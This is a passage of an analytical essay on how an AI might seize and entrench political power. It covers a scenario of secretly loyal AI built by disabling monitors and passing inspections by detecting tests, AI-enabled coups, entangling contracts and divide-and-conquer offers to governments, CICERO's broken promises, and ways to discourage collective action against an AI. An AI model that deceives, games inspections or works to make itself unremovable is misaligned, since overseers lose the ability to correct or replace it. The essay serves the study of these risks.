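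In July 2027 the chief executive fears that the government will push him aside. He asks a version of the company's AI that never refuses a request and keeps no logs whether he could make future models secretly loyal to him. It says he could if somebody switched off certain monitors. In August he pretends to investigate insider threats and gets the remaining permissions from a few submissive employees. The AI then trains its successor to appear to follow the company's rules while really serving him. The training takes great technical ability, but he gets the permissions through ordinary office intrigue. He is lucky that the company recently discovered real Chinese spies, which makes his excuse believable, and that none of the employees talks.

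The president then puts a committee in charge of the company. A few members consider taking more power for themselves, but the AI frightens them off by exaggerating the risks. Kastner describes the AI as superhumanly persuasive, though a gifted human courtier might have done this too. Next, the AI and the committee lobby the government to merge all American AI projects into one to stay ahead of China. Top human lobbyists could do that, especially as many officials would already be worried about China. The suspicious heads of rival companies insist on having their own AIs inspect OpenBrain's system. It passes because it can recognise the tests and hack the equipment, which takes superhuman technical skill.

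By late 2028 the AI runs the algorithms of most social media sites or writes their code. It promotes good news about the chief executive, writes his speeches and tells him what to post. It also helps his rivals, but less effectively, and sometimes sabotages them at important moments. One of the chief executive's allies wins the presidential election and makes him a special adviser. A good campaign team could do any one of these things, but doing them all across a whole country without leaving proof would take more than human skill. It would also take luck, because the chief executive needs an ally who is already a credible candidate, and that ally still has to win.

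The chief executive gradually replaces the president's advisers with people loyal to him, without running for office. Eventually, Chinese diplomats negotiate with him first and the two presidents meet only for the ceremony. Kastner compares him to a shogun, the military ruler who governed Japan while the emperor kept the throne. A top human politician who had such an ally in office could reach this last stage. A footnote describes a quicker way to the presidency itself, modelled on Gerald Ford, who became president in 1974 without having been elected president or vice president. The AI would find or invent a scandal that forced the vice president out, and the president would nominate the chief executive as the replacement. The president would then have to leave office too.

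### How good at politics the AI must be

Commenters on Kastner's scenario disagreed about how much political skill it requires. One doubted that biased social media and slightly worse advice for rivals could raise the odds of a particular person becoming dictator more than tenfold, because many people want power and push hard for their own side. The commenter did not think that TikTok, for example, could have put a much more pro-Beijing candidate in power. The commenter also argued that a stronger push would probably alert the losers, and that the AI would then need a huge cover-up, making the plan much less subtle.

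The effect of a tenfold increase in the chief executive's odds depends on where they start. If he begins with 1 chance in 1,000 of taking over, his odds go from 1 to 999 to 10 to 999, a probability of about 1%. If he begins with 1 chance in 10, they go from 1 to 9 to 10 to 9, or about 53%. Kastner stressed in the discussion that the man starts with power and prestige and is "not some random guy". But one reply pointed out that if a chief executive had a 10% chance of taking over without a secretly loyal AI, that would already be alarming.

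Another commenter argued that political skill at the top human level would be enough, because the AI is a collective of millions. A single humanoid robot would have to be an astonishing fighter to defeat the US Army, but a million robots that were expert fighters could probably defeat it. Kastner had imagined an AI with superhuman political skill, but he tentatively agreed that one at the top human level would have a good chance if it also knew what everybody wanted and could coordinate its influence on all of them. The sceptic later learned that *AI 2027* rates this AI as "wildly superhuman" at politics and accepted that such a system would probably succeed, but remained doubtful about anything weaker.

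The comparison with robots is not quite fair, because a million advisers would compete for the attention of the same few officials, whereas a million robots can attack in a million places. Copies would be more useful for gathering information, such as which senator is short of money or which minister is about to resign. A third commenter saw another gap in the argument, because nudging large groups of people is different from getting a particular person to do a particular thing.

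AI advertising and covert chatbots achieved little in 2026, which fits the sceptic's doubts about social media. Those doubts apply less to the scenes inside the committee and the White House, where the AI has to influence perhaps a dozen people who already listen to it. Skill equal to that of the best humans could be enough there, if the AI had first gained that access. In both stories it gains access mainly by being useful. Neither story shows how an AI that started without access would win a national contest by political skill alone.

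### Who is using whom

In Kastner's story, a human uses an AI to gain power. If the AI had its own aims and planned to discard the chief executive later, almost everything would still happen the same way, including the speeches, the loyal advisers and the friendly president. The AI Futures Project notes that the two cases look "basically identical from the outside".

Only a disagreement between the chief executive and the AI would show which was using the other. He could try to find out early by giving an order that a disloyal AI would have strong reason to resist, such as letting an independent team retrain it. A disloyal system might obey many small orders and then give a convincing reason for postponing that one. Since he relies on its advice about nearly everything, he would struggle to judge whether the reason was sound.

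He would have to be extremely confident that the AI was loyal, even though he could not inspect its goals. The project suggests that this risk might deter people from trying such a coup. That seems optimistic, because ambitious people often overestimate their control over their allies, as the conservatives who made Hitler chancellor did.

### Replacing the people a ruler needs

A human who seized power with AI could make it easier for the AI to take over later. In their Forethought report on AI-enabled coups, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar note that people might attempt a coup with AI systems that hide their real aims, and that the coup could succeed for a while before the systems took power for themselves.

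The report's main argument is that coups are difficult now because even a dictator needs soldiers to fight, civil servants to carry out policy and workers to keep the economy going, which spreads power through society. South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, depended on soldiers in this way when he declared martial law in December 2024. They entered the parliament building, but many were reluctant to use force, and within hours lawmakers had got inside and voted unanimously to lift the order. If machines had been guarding the building, the result might have depended on how their developers had designed them to act when the president's orders conflicted with the law.

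The report describes three ways AI could remove this check. Leaders could replace staff with AI systems loyal only to them. Someone could build hidden loyalties into systems that other people trust, as Kastner's chief executive does. Or a few people could have sole access to AI far better than anyone else's at strategy, hacking and weapons design. These dangers can add to one another. For example, a head of state with sole access to the best strategic AI could ask it how to get loyal systems into the army.

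One of the report's examples is an army that buys robot soldiers during a crisis. The robots' makers train them to obey both the law and the head of state, but nobody settles which comes first, so in some situations they will obey illegal orders. In another example, a popular president puts AI systems throughout the government and has them prioritize presidential directives, with minimal checks for legality. Officials resign and the media object, but the president still replaces human staff, and the courts allow it.

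The April 2025 report describes AI far more capable than what existed at the time. It estimates that if AI becomes as efficient as the human brain, by 2030 a company could run one to ten billion copies, each working about five times as many hours as a person, which would equal 5 to 50 billion workers. Physical work such as guarding a building or collecting rubbish would also require robots, and these would have to improve greatly before a ruler could do without people altogether. But a coup does not always require replacing everyone. The report notes that some have succeeded with just a few battalions because the plotters kept the rest of the army from intervening.

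An AI that relies on social skill could persuade one leader to replace soldiers and officials with machines, rather than having to keep winning over thousands of people, any of whom might refuse an order or call a journalist. The leader would probably like the idea, because machines do not leak secrets or go on strike, and might not ask whose orders the machines would ultimately follow. If an AI adviser recommends replacing staff with copies of itself, it may simply be giving good advice about costs, but the same advice would also help it most if it wanted power.

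### The ordinary limits on office

Until such a replacement happens, an AI that governs through a politician is subject to most of the limits that politicians face.

Fixed terms remove people from office, but not their advisers. Vladimir Putin reached Russia's limit of two consecutive terms in 2008, served as prime minister under an ally, and returned to the presidency four years later. An AI could do something similar with a series of proxies. If a ministry kept the same AI system when the minister changed, the AI would not need a new proxy, because it would know the files and the new minister would not. Permanent civil servants have long had this advantage over their ministers. A new government could replace the system, but it would lose that knowledge and might work more slowly for months.

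A party can remove a leader faster than voters can. Britain's Conservatives forced out Liz Truss in 2022 after about seven weeks as prime minister, because her budget had caused turmoil in the financial markets and her colleagues feared for their seats. An AI that held power through a prime minister could lose it in the same way after one bad policy. It could reduce the risk by also advising the likely successors, but they would be rivals for the job, and each would gain from exposing another's dependence on the AI.

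Rivals have good reason to look for such a secret, as a close human parallel in South Korea shows. In 2016 journalists obtained a tablet computer showing that Choi Soon-sil, an old friend of President Park Geun-hye with no official post, had been receiving and editing her speeches. Huge crowds protested, parliament impeached Park by 234 votes to 56, and the Constitutional Court removed her the following March. Park had won her election fairly, but she lost office partly because people objected to secret influence by someone they had not elected. An AI adviser's logs could contain similar evidence.

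The parallel is weaker if everyone knows about the adviser. Choi's role was a scandal because it was hidden and because she used it to obtain money from companies. If a prime minister openly uses an approved AI system, there is no hidden role to expose. Critics would have to show that the advice served the AI's own aims, which is much harder than finding the tablet that exposed Choi's role.

Courts can cancel unlawful decisions, but somebody usually has to bring a case, and cases take time. Albania's Constitutional Court decided on Diella's title almost thirteen months after the appointment. It also ruled only on the legal questions before it, and a court limited in this way would have even less basis to intervene if a minister lawfully chose to follow bad advice. Civil servants notice problems earlier because they see drafts and know what their department can do. They can ask for orders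 in writing, work slowly or warn parliament. This protection weakens as the AI takes over the drafting, since fewer people would know what the minister had wanted.

All these limits work better against an AI that depends on one politician than against one that much of the government consults. Replacing a prime minister does little to reduce the AI's influence if the opposition leader, the senior civil servants and the judges' clerks all use it too. But it would be unusual for so many officials to rely on the same AI, and each organisation that chose a different supplier would make this harder to achieve.

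### Keeping power after winning it

Winning an election does not secure lasting power, because other people can withdraw the legal authority that comes with office. An AI that relies on a human office-holder is even less secure, because an illness, a quarrel or a change of software can end its influence over that person. An AI that had to win every election, keep every proxy loyal and survive every investigation would eventually fail at one of them.

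The AI might therefore use its time in office to make itself harder to remove. It could have the politician change the rules, as elected leaders who become dictators often do, but this tends to alarm opponents before the change is complete. Replacing soldiers and officials with machines would be more durable, but depends on technology that may take years to build and install. Kastner's chief executive avoids both problems for a time by leaving Congress and the president in place and making them depend on him. He can do this only because nearly everyone already uses his AI and rival projects no longer offer a real alternative.

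An AI without that monopoly could use an ordinary term in office to sign contracts that would be expensive for the next government to cancel. The adviser in the invented story signs such contracts for the electricity grid and the pension funds. A new prime minister could dismiss the adviser immediately, but would then have to explain to pensioners and two neighbouring countries who would pay the resulting costs.

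## Negotiation and agreements that are hard to leave

A set of contracts can leave everyone who signs worse off, even if nobody forced or deceived them. This happens when part of the harm from each contract falls on people outside it. In the invented story, the wage guarantee is good for the union, but it also makes the AI harder to remove, which harms everyone. The union still has good reason to sign, because its members get the whole benefit of the guarantee and bear only a small part of the harm.

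### Why customers sign with a monopolist

Economists know this problem from contracts in which customers promise a monopolist not to buy from anyone else. Chicago School economists argued that a monopolist could not profit from such contracts if their only purpose was to keep a rival out. Customers would demand compensation for losing the rival's lower prices, and the monopolist could not afford it. High prices cost customers more than they earn the monopolist, because customers also go without things they would have bought at the lower price.

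*Naked Exclusion* (Rasmusen, Ramseyer and Wiley, 1991) found a gap in this argument. A rival may need a minimum number of customers before it is worth starting. Suppose there are 100 customers and a rival needs 15. Once the monopolist has signed up 86, only 14 are left and the rival does not enter. A customer who expects the others to sign therefore loses nothing by signing too, and will do so for a tiny payment. If everyone expects the others to refuse, everyone refuses and the rival enters. Both outcomes are stable, and which one occurs depends on what customers expect. The offer can shift those expectations, since customers may reason that the monopolist would not have made it without expecting most of them to accept.

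Rasmusen and his co-authors wrote about companies such as the aluminium producer Alcoa, which got electricity companies to promise not to supply its rivals. Their model applies to an AI's agreements with governments only by analogy, and the analogy holds only if replacing the AI requires several governments to act at once.

### Ten governments and one AI

Suppose ten governments depend on the same AI provider and can replace it only if at least six of them are free to act. Replacing it is worth 10 to each free government. A government that has signed an exclusive contract stays tied to the AI and gains nothing. If none of them sign, the ten governments gain 100 in total by replacing it. The AI can prevent this by signing up five, because that leaves only five free, one fewer than they need.

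If each government expects the others to sign, it also expects the replacement to fail whether or not it signs. It therefore loses nothing by signing and will accept almost any payment. All ten may sign and lose the 100 in return for very small payments.

If the governments expect each other to refuse, signing means giving up 10, so the AI has to pay each signatory that much. But it needs only five signatures, so it can offer 10 each to five governments and nothing to the rest, spending 50 to impose a total loss of 100. The five that sign break even, while the other five lose 10 each without having agreed to anything. In 2000 the economists Ilya Segal and Michael Whinston pointed out how much a seller gains from being able to treat buyers differently in this way. The five losers could try to pay the others not to sign, but they would have to organise this before the AI closed its deals.

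The AI can lower the price by asking the governments one after another. Suppose that each decision is public and final, and everyone knows that the AI values keeping its position at 60. If the first five governments refused, the AI would need all of the remaining five and would pay them 10 each, since 50 is less than 60. When six governments are left and the AI still needs five, the first of the six therefore knows that if it refuses, the AI will buy the other five. Refusing would not save the replacement, so it signs for almost nothing. Every other government can reason the same way, so the AI gets its five contracts almost free because everyone knows it would have paid 50.

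This can work even for an AI that could not afford to pay 10 for each of the five signatures. Suppose its position is worth 35 to it. With six governments left to ask and five signatures needed, it can pay the first two 10 each. It then needs three of the remaining four. If one refused, the AI would be willing to pay the other three 10 each, so none of the four can stop it alone, and they sign for almost nothing. The governments it asked earlier can foresee this, so they also gain nothing by refusing.

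Rasmusen and colleagues give a similar example with 100 customers. The monopolist needs 90 signatures, earns 10 from each customer and costs each of them 14. Buying 90 signatures would cost 1,260, which is more than the 1,000 it could earn. But if it asks the customers one after another, it can get the signatures for free.

### When the trick fails

These results depend on the strong assumptions that the AI makes take-it-or-leave-it offers and that the governments decide separately. If governments could bargain, one whose signature was crucial might demand most of what the AI stood to gain. Rasmusen and his co-authors say that exclusion is unlikely if customers can communicate easily.

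In *Naked Exclusion*, an experiment on the same kind of contract, Landeo and Spier (2009) found that letting buyers talk to each other made exclusion less likely when the seller had to make every buyer the same offer. When buyers could talk, however, exclusion was more likely if the seller could make them different offers, and communication led such sellers to use divide-and-conquer offers. Governments talk to each other constantly, so an AI would probably have to offer some of them much better terms than others. This is the kind of favouritism that causes resentment if others discover it.

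The minimum size of a replacement matters even more. If each government could replace the AI by itself, the other nine contracts would not affect it. Each would demand 10 to sign, and the AI would have to pay all ten in full. In a reply to Segal and Whinston, also called *Naked Exclusion*, Rasmusen, Ramseyer and Wiley (2000) stressed that exclusionary contracts are normally unprofitable and work only "under certain limited conditions", one of which is that firms must reach some minimum scale. A government that uses an AI to draft letters can usually switch to another supplier on its own, so the model does not apply. It fits better where several countries share one electricity grid, or where only a group of them could pay for a new system.

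### The broker's position

Each government decides what to accept based on what it believes about the other nine. If the governments all negotiate with the AI but seldom with each other, the AI is a *broker*, and it controls much of what each government knows about the rest. It could tell every government that most of the others have already signed. A phone call between two governments might expose the lie. But if the governments believe the claim and sign, it becomes true, and nobody may ever find out that it was false when the AI made it.

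Cosimo de' Medici, the banker who took control of Florence in 1434, held a position like this. *Robust Action and the Rise of the Medici, 1400-1434* (Padgett and Ansell, 1993) uses historical records to map the marriages, business dealings, loans and friendships among 92 of the city's leading families. The Medici married into old, wealthy families from other parts of the city and did business with newly risen families near their home. Only 14% of their marriages were within their own quarter, but 59% of their business ties were. For a group of other top families, the figures were 36% and 31%.

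The Medici's two sets of supporters despised each other and seldom met. Most had few links to the rest of the elite except through the Medici, and 93% of the families in this position joined the Medici party. To rebel, they would have needed to trust each other, communicate without the Medici knowing, and offer each other something better than what they had. Scientia's profile of Padgett's research, *Professor John F. Padgett*, adds that Cosimo could tell different groups contradictory things with little risk of discovery, because he was the only person who belonged to all of them.

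The Medici's opponents were much better connected to each other than the Medici's supporters were, but they failed to act together. When their leader, Rinaldo Albizzi, told them to bring their troops to a square and seize the city hall, only some came. Those who did looked around, talked it over and began to drift away. The Medici's supporters assembled at once, although Cosimo was in exile in Venice. Padgett and Ansell think the opponents had too many families of equal rank, each of which could claim to lead and consulted its own friends in private. Being able to talk is not enough for a group to act together if nobody can settle what it will do.

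Cosimo rarely gave public speeches, and he held the city's highest office for only three two-month terms. He answered people who came to him for favours with little more than "Yes my son, I shall look into that." Padgett and Ansell conclude that he did not design his party and realised only late what he could do with it. An AI that thousands of officials consult could likewise become the main link between them just by answering their requests, without anyone, including its developers, having planned it.

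The comparison is limited because snobbery and distance already kept Cosimo's supporters apart, whereas ministers in neighbouring countries can talk directly through embassies, summits and phone calls. An AI broker would do best among parties who already distrusted each other, or who found communicating through the AI so convenient that they stopped talking directly.

### What makes leaving costly

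In the model, a government that signs an agreement with the AI remains bound by it. Real governments can break contracts, so for an agreement to last, they must stand to lose a lot by leaving.

Dependence can make an agreement hard to leave. If the AI has run the grid for six years, the engineers who used to run it may have retired, and the remaining staff may not know how. The AI can also link separate issues, so that a country that leaves the grid also loses its river rights. Penalties are easier to see because the contract states them. In 2008 Chicago leased its parking meters to a private company for 75 years in return for about $1.15 billion, and the city has to compensate the company when it takes metered spaces out of use. That deal will still bind councils elected decades later. Finally, if every large customer signs with one supplier, its competitors may close, leaving customers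 with nobody to switch to.

Several small losses can together keep a government from leaving an arrangement. Suppose that leaving is worth 10 to the government, but it would lose 4 by retraining staff, 5 by giving up river rights and 3 by paying a cancellation fee. It would accept any one of these losses in order to leave, but together they come to 12, so it stays. If different ministries negotiated the three agreements, perhaps nobody added up the losses.

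Most long contracts are hard to leave for legitimate reasons. A supplier that builds a power station for one customer, for example, needs some assurance that the customer will not leave once it is built. An agreement designed to trap the other party would therefore look much like an ordinary one, and an AI could honestly defend each clause as normal business practice.

### CICERO's broken promises

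To arrange such deals, an AI would have to negotiate well. An early test was *Diplomacy*, a board game in which seven players compete to conquer Europe. Players form alliances in private, then reveal their moves simultaneously, and they are free to break their promises. In 2022 Meta published CICERO, a system that played 40 games against people online. It scored more than twice the human average and finished in the top 10% of those who played more than once. One part of CICERO predicted the other players' moves and planned its own, and a language model wrote messages to fit the plan.

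Meta's researchers said that they had trained CICERO to be "largely honest and helpful" and that it would never intentionally backstab its allies. Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023) examined the game transcripts in *AI Deception* and disagreed. In one game CICERO, playing France, agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea. It then promised to defend England if anyone attacked there. Once England believed this, CICERO told Germany that they were ready to invade. In another game it broke a non-aggression agreement with Russia and explained that it had expected Russia to attack first. After a technical fault took it offline for ten minutes, it told a player that it had been on the phone with its girlfriend.

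The dispute is partly about what counts as deception. Meta had trained CICERO to send messages that matched its current plan, so it could make a promise sincerely and break it after the plan changed. Park and colleagues reply that this cannot explain the North Sea case, because CICERO had agreed on the attack with Germany before it reassured England. The order of the messages supports them. However, their examples do not show how often CICERO did this, and good human players also betray their allies.

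Whichever side is right, CICERO's allies could not rely on it to keep its promises. It still won, partly because the games were anonymous and England's player could not warn CICERO's next opponent. An AI that negotiated treaties under its own name would find it much harder to hide a past betrayal from new partners.

### Experiments with newer negotiators

Large companies, including Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone, already use AI to negotiate for them (MIT Sloan, 2026). Research on AI negotiation has moved from board games to simulated business deals.

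*Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues, 2025) describes the largest of these experiments, a competition in which 278 participants from more than 40 countries wrote instructions for AI agents. The agents then held 180,098 negotiations with each other over the price of goods, a rental contract and a job offer. A language model rated how strongly each set of instructions emphasised warmth (being friendly and understanding) and dominance (being firm and pressing one's own interests). Warm agents did better overall because they reached more deals, although they earned fewer points per deal than cold agents. Dominant agents got more out of the deals they made but were more likely to end up without one. Some agents also used tricks that would not work on a person, such as inserting hidden commands into their messages.

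These are correlations between instructions and results, and both sides were machines. But the pattern is relevant to the case of the ten governments, because the AI there mainly needs governments to sign. It can accept slightly worse terms if being friendly gets it the fifth contract.

*PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) compared AI agents with trained students on exercises from business-school negotiation courses. In an exercise about settling the terms of a job offer, 23 pairs of students achieved 87% of the greatest possible joint gain. Pairs of GPT-5 agents achieved 96%, and pairs of Claude Opus 4.5 agents achieved 80%. When the researchers gave the models a procedure for tracking the other side's preferences and planning each round, none of them did significantly worse than the students. In 144 sessions of students against AI, GPT-5 matched or exceeded the students. The students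 had just taken a negotiation course, and some had received extra training for the exercise, but they were playing for course credit and a lottery prize, so the stakes were far lower than in a treaty negotiation.

Zhu and colleagues also assessed how often the models lied. The rate was about 40% for Gemini 3 Pro, 34% for GPT-5.2 and 32% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, while xAI's models had rates in the single digits or low double digits. Since the rates differ so much between models of similar ability, developers can probably influence how often a model lies, and good bargaining doesn't seem to require lying.

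AI does not always bargain harder than people. *Strategic tradeoffs between humans and AI in multi-agent bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared people, language models and agents based on probability theory in the same multiplayer trading games. The probability-based agents made aggressive offers that others often rejected, but still gained the most. People and language models did about equally well overall.

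When AIs bargain with each other, the weaker one can lose badly. In one setting of the simulated supply-chain negotiations in *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), the least capable models accepted loss-making contracts 22.4% of the time, mid-level models 0.6% of the time, and the most capable models never. Losses can also be small, as in retail negotiations where buyers with a weaker agent paid about 2% more, according to Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation*, an article on the research behind *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025). More seriously, one agent ignored its instructions and bought a $900 phone for someone who wanted to spend $500. A small country whose AI is worse than the broker's could therefore overpay a little every time, or occasionally sign a disastrous agreement.

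People may still let AI negotiate for them. In *Choose Your Agent* (2026), more than 200 participants could use AI as an adviser or have it negotiate in their place. They preferred the adviser, which left them in control, but did better when the AI negotiated, according to a summary in *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* (Yang and Nyarko, 2026). Governments that noticed such a difference would be under pressure to delegate negotiations to AI.

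Yang and Nyarko's own experiment comes closest to testing a broker. Pairs of people negotiated the sale of a web address, and 319 of the 344 participants reached an agreement. In half the experiment, GPT-4.1 then interviewed the buyer and the seller separately and in confidence, and proposed a new deal that replaced the old one only if both accepted. Both accepted 87% of the time. These participants rated their satisfaction with the final agreement 0.74 points higher on a seven-point scale than those who kept their first deal. The AI rarely changed the price and mostly added terms that the two sides had not thought of.

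People had good reason to be open with this go-between. A buyer in a hurry hides her deadline while the price is undecided, because the seller could use it against her. Once the price is settled, she can reveal it safely, since the first deal stands unless she agrees to a better one. But this is safe only if the go-between wants nothing for itself. An AI with its own aims could offer the same service, learn everyone's deadlines and weaknesses, and use them in the next negotiation. The experiment suggests that an AI could become a broker honestly, by improving people's deals, but the stakes were low and the participants were negotiating over a fictional website.

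### Why anyone would trust an AI's promises

The main obstacle is that the AI may later break its side of the bargain. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein analyses this as a *commitment problem*, in which both sides would prefer a deal to fighting but cannot trust each other to keep it. He considers AIs that are roughly as powerful as humans and have goals that conflict with ours.

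Goldstein starts from a standard model of war. Two sides dispute some resources, and fighting destroys part of them. If each has a 50% chance of winning and war destroys 20%, each can expect 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 of the total from fighting. Both would do better under any division that gives each more than 0.4, such as an even split.

The split may not last if one side is growing stronger. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the AI's chance of winning will soon rise to 90%. It could then expect 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 from fighting and would accept no less, leaving people with at most 0.28. If people foresee this, they may prefer to fight now for 0.4. Goldstein expects such shifts because AI systems keep improving, sometimes suddenly. He also points out that some bargains themselves shift power. Agreeing to an off switch weakens the AI, for example, and agreeing to let the AI improve itself weakens people's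 position.

An entangling agreement is a bargain of this second kind. The union's wage guarantee is valuable while the AI could still be removed, but once enough contracts are in place, the AI no longer needs the union's goodwill. A careful union leader would ask whether the AI would still honor the guarantee at that point.

Goldstein's other concern is a shortage of *focal points*, solutions that people settle on without discussion because they stand out. If people are offered a prize for all naming the same positive number, most choose 1. The economist Thomas Schelling argued that enemies limit wars in a similar way, by stopping at a coastline or avoiding nuclear weapons. Such limits often depend on the two sides being similar, since an army spares enemy civilians partly to protect its own. An AI may have no civilians, cities or territory, so the two sides might not recognise the same stopping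 points or be able to respond to a violation in kind. Goldstein is writing about war, but a treaty with an AI could face the same problem. If a country cuts power to one data centre for repairs, both sides may be unsure whether this is a minor breach or the start of an attack.

### How an AI could become a credible broker

The commitment problem is serious, but an AI has ways around it. It can keep its side of a deal first, for example by transferring the river rights before the minister signs. It can also act through a company or a government, so that people rely on a court to enforce the contract rather than on the AI's good intentions. Goldstein suggests giving AIs the right to own property and make contracts, because trade gives both sides more to lose from war. Those rights would also make it easier for an AI to bind people with agreements.

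Reputation also gives an AI a strong reason to be honest when one model deals with everybody, because a single proven lie could damage everyone's trust in it. That reason weakens as the AI gets close to no longer needing anyone's trust. Ten years of honest dealing are therefore good evidence that the AI will be honest in the eleventh year only if it still has as much to lose from being caught lying.

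An AI's dependence on human workers can also reassure people, since the AI has a reason to keep paying workers it still needs. In the ten-government example, a government that doesn't trust the AI may still sign if it thinks the others will sign anyway, because a small payment in advance is better than nothing.

Several of these methods make divide and conquer harder. The AI is easiest to trust if its promises are public and independent people can inspect its records. But if the general can read what the AI told the union, the AI can no longer lie to him about a strike. To be believed, an AI would have to give up much of its freedom to tell different people different things, though it could still openly offer some people better terms than others.

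Human negotiators can also include ways to leave in an agreement. A contract might expire after three years, require the AI's owner to hand over all the data needed to switch, or let a government cancel without penalty if the AI gains control of a competitor. The ten governments could insist that all the contracts end as soon as any six governments give notice. Five signed contracts would then block nothing, because the governments that had signed could still join the others.

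The AI could respond by offering each government a better price without the clause. Each would be tempted, because the clause protects all ten while the discount goes only to the one that gives it up. The governments would therefore do better to agree on the clause among themselves before any of them negotiates alone. They would also need to keep some engineers who can run the grid and practise running it without the AI, because a right to leave is of little use to a country that cannot supply its own power afterwards.

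## How collective action against an AI could be broken up

The ten governments in the contract example face a collective action problem, because each is tempted to take the discount instead of insisting on a way out. An AI that wanted to keep power would benefit from such problems even if it had not caused them, and it could also make them worse.

### Free riders and nervous allies

In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson argued that members of a large group tend to *free ride*, leaving the work to others because they will share in the result whether or not they help. Suppose 10,000 citizens could force their government to drop its AI adviser by each paying £50 towards a legal campaign, and success is worth £500 to each of them. If one person's £50 raises the chance of success by 1 in 10,000, their expected gain is 5 pence. Each person does better by keeping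 the money, whatever the others do, so the campaign never starts.

Other groups fail even though nobody in them wants a free ride. In the invented story, assume that the general and the union leader can remove the AI only if both of them move against it. Success is worth 10 to each, moving alone costs 30 because it ends a career, and doing nothing is worth 0. If the general thinks the union will act with probability p, then acting is worth

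10p − 30(1 − p),

which is positive only if p is above 0.75. Game theorists call this an *assurance game*. It has two stable outcomes, one in which both act and one in which neither does, and which of them occurs depends on what each expects of the other.

The AI can therefore stop the general from acting by lowering his confidence that the union will act from 80% to 70%, without convincing him that it will stay at home. The more people a plan needs, the more confident he has to be in each of them. If the foreign minister has to act too, and the general thinks that she and the union leader are each 85% likely to do so independently, the chance that both will is only about 72%, so he won't act.

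One way to tell free riding from a lack of assurance is to ask how people would respond to news that everyone else is going to act. A free rider would be even more inclined to stay home, while a nervous ally would join in. An organiser can reduce free riding by changing what people gain or lose, for example by giving strike pay only to union members. Nervous allies need believable information about what others will do, such as a pledge that takes effect only when enough people have signed it. Neither remedy solves the other problem, since strike pay would not reassure the general and a list of pledges would not get £50 out of someone who hopes that the other 9,999 will pay. Real groups often have both problems, so an organiser who fixes only one may see little improvement.

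Accurate information may still not be enough for people to act together if they receive it privately. If a journalist tells the general in confidence that the union is ready to strike, and tells the union leader in confidence that the general is ready to act, both are better informed, but the general does not know that the union leader has heard about him. He may hold back because he expects her to doubt him and do the same. They lack common knowledge, which a short meeting could have given them. The political scientist Michael Chwe argues in *Rational Ritual* (2001) that rallies, ceremonies and very popular broadcasts owe much of their force to common knowledge, because everyone watching knows that the others are watching too.

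AI assistants could make common knowledge harder to establish. When a newspaper prints something false, its competitors can say so in front of the same public. Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) point out in *Safe Models Do Not Guarantee Safe Societies* that conversations with an assistant are private and have no common forum. They worry that nobody would notice a bias that all the conversations shared. The same privacy would also weaken an honest warning. A million people might each hear from their own assistant that the government's adviser is dangerous, without learning that the others had heard it too.

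The case of citizens facing a ruler combines these difficulties. Weingast (1997), in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law*, treats the defence of people's rights against officials as a coordination problem among citizens, who find it hard to solve without some central direction because their interests differ. Democracy is stable when officials find it in their own interest to respect its limits, and they will if they expect citizens to react together to a violation. For that, citizens must roughly agree on what counts as a violation. A president who cancels an election gives everyone the same signal on the same day. An AI that gives good advice and signs lawful contracts might never do anything so obvious, and its opponents would have to choose when to act without such a signal.

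### One person in a crowd of a hundred

Two groups with almost identical opinions can behave very differently. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) illustrates this with an imaginary crowd of 100 people. Each person has a *threshold*, the number of others who must be rioting before that person joins in. The thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each. The person with a threshold of 0 starts the riot alone by breaking a window. The person with a threshold of 1 then joins, those two bring in the person with a threshold of 2, and so on until all 100 are rioting.

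If someone with a threshold of 2 replaces the person with a threshold of 1, the first person still breaks a window, but nobody joins in because everyone else needs to see at least two rioters. A newspaper would probably report a mob of radicals in the first case and a lone troublemaker among respectable citizens in the second, though 99 of the 100 people are the same.

The general rule is short. Let J(t) be the share of the crowd that has joined by time t, and let F(x) be the share of people whose threshold is x or less. Then

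J(t + 1) = F(J(t)),

and the crowd stops growing when F(J) = J. In the first crowd that happens at 100%, and in the second at 1%. Granovetter applied the model to strikes and voting as well as riots, since a worker who is thinking of striking also looks at how many others have already committed themselves.

The example suggests that an AI trying to prevent a strike could achieve almost as much with one well-chosen conversation as with a hundred. Adding 1 to everyone's threshold, which makes the whole crowd slightly more cautious, would reduce the number of rioters from 100 to 0. Adding 1 to the right person's threshold alone would reduce it to 1. An opinion poll would hardly detect a change in one person, so experiments that measure average opinion could miss this kind of influence.

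But the AI would have to know who the right person was. If it mistook someone with a threshold of 60 for the person with a threshold of 1, 60 people would still riot. If it chose at random, about 50 would riot on average. People don't record their thresholds, and most probably don't know their own. A threshold may also change if someone sleeps badly or quarrels with their boss. An AI that read a union's internal messages could guess better than an outsider, but in this example even a small error would let more people riot. An organiser can also repair the damage by bringing one friend who is willing to go second.

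Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, found another reason for doubt. Granovetter assumed that people join exactly when the crowd reaches their threshold. Macy and Evtushenko simulated groups of 100 people whose thresholds followed a bell curve around 25, and let them mistakenly join too early or drop out, at an average rate of about 3%. Without mistakes, nearly everyone joined in only a quarter of the groups, and the rest failed because of small chance gaps between thresholds. With mistakes, practically all the groups reached full participation within 25 rounds, because someone eventually filled the gap by accident. When thresholds were evenly spread, as in Granovetter's crowd, mistakes made the result only modestly more predictable.

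Group size mattered a great deal. With 1,000 people and the same amount of randomness, everyone joined within about ten rounds. With ten people, the results remained almost as unpredictable as before, because fewer people could join by mistake and there were larger gaps to fill. So an AI would probably fail to hold back a large, angry public by discouraging a few individuals. It would have a much better chance with a cabinet, a company board or three worried officials, where the one person ready to act second may have no substitute.

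### A model of a divided movement

*Divide-and-Conquer Dynamics in AI-Driven Disempowerment* (Park and Tegmark, 2023) models divided opposition to AI as a conflict between two movements. The first wants to restrict AI to uses that help human workers, and the second wants to deploy AI without such limits. The first movement has m parts and the second has n. In total, the second is s times as strong as the first, where strength includes money, people, public support and morale.

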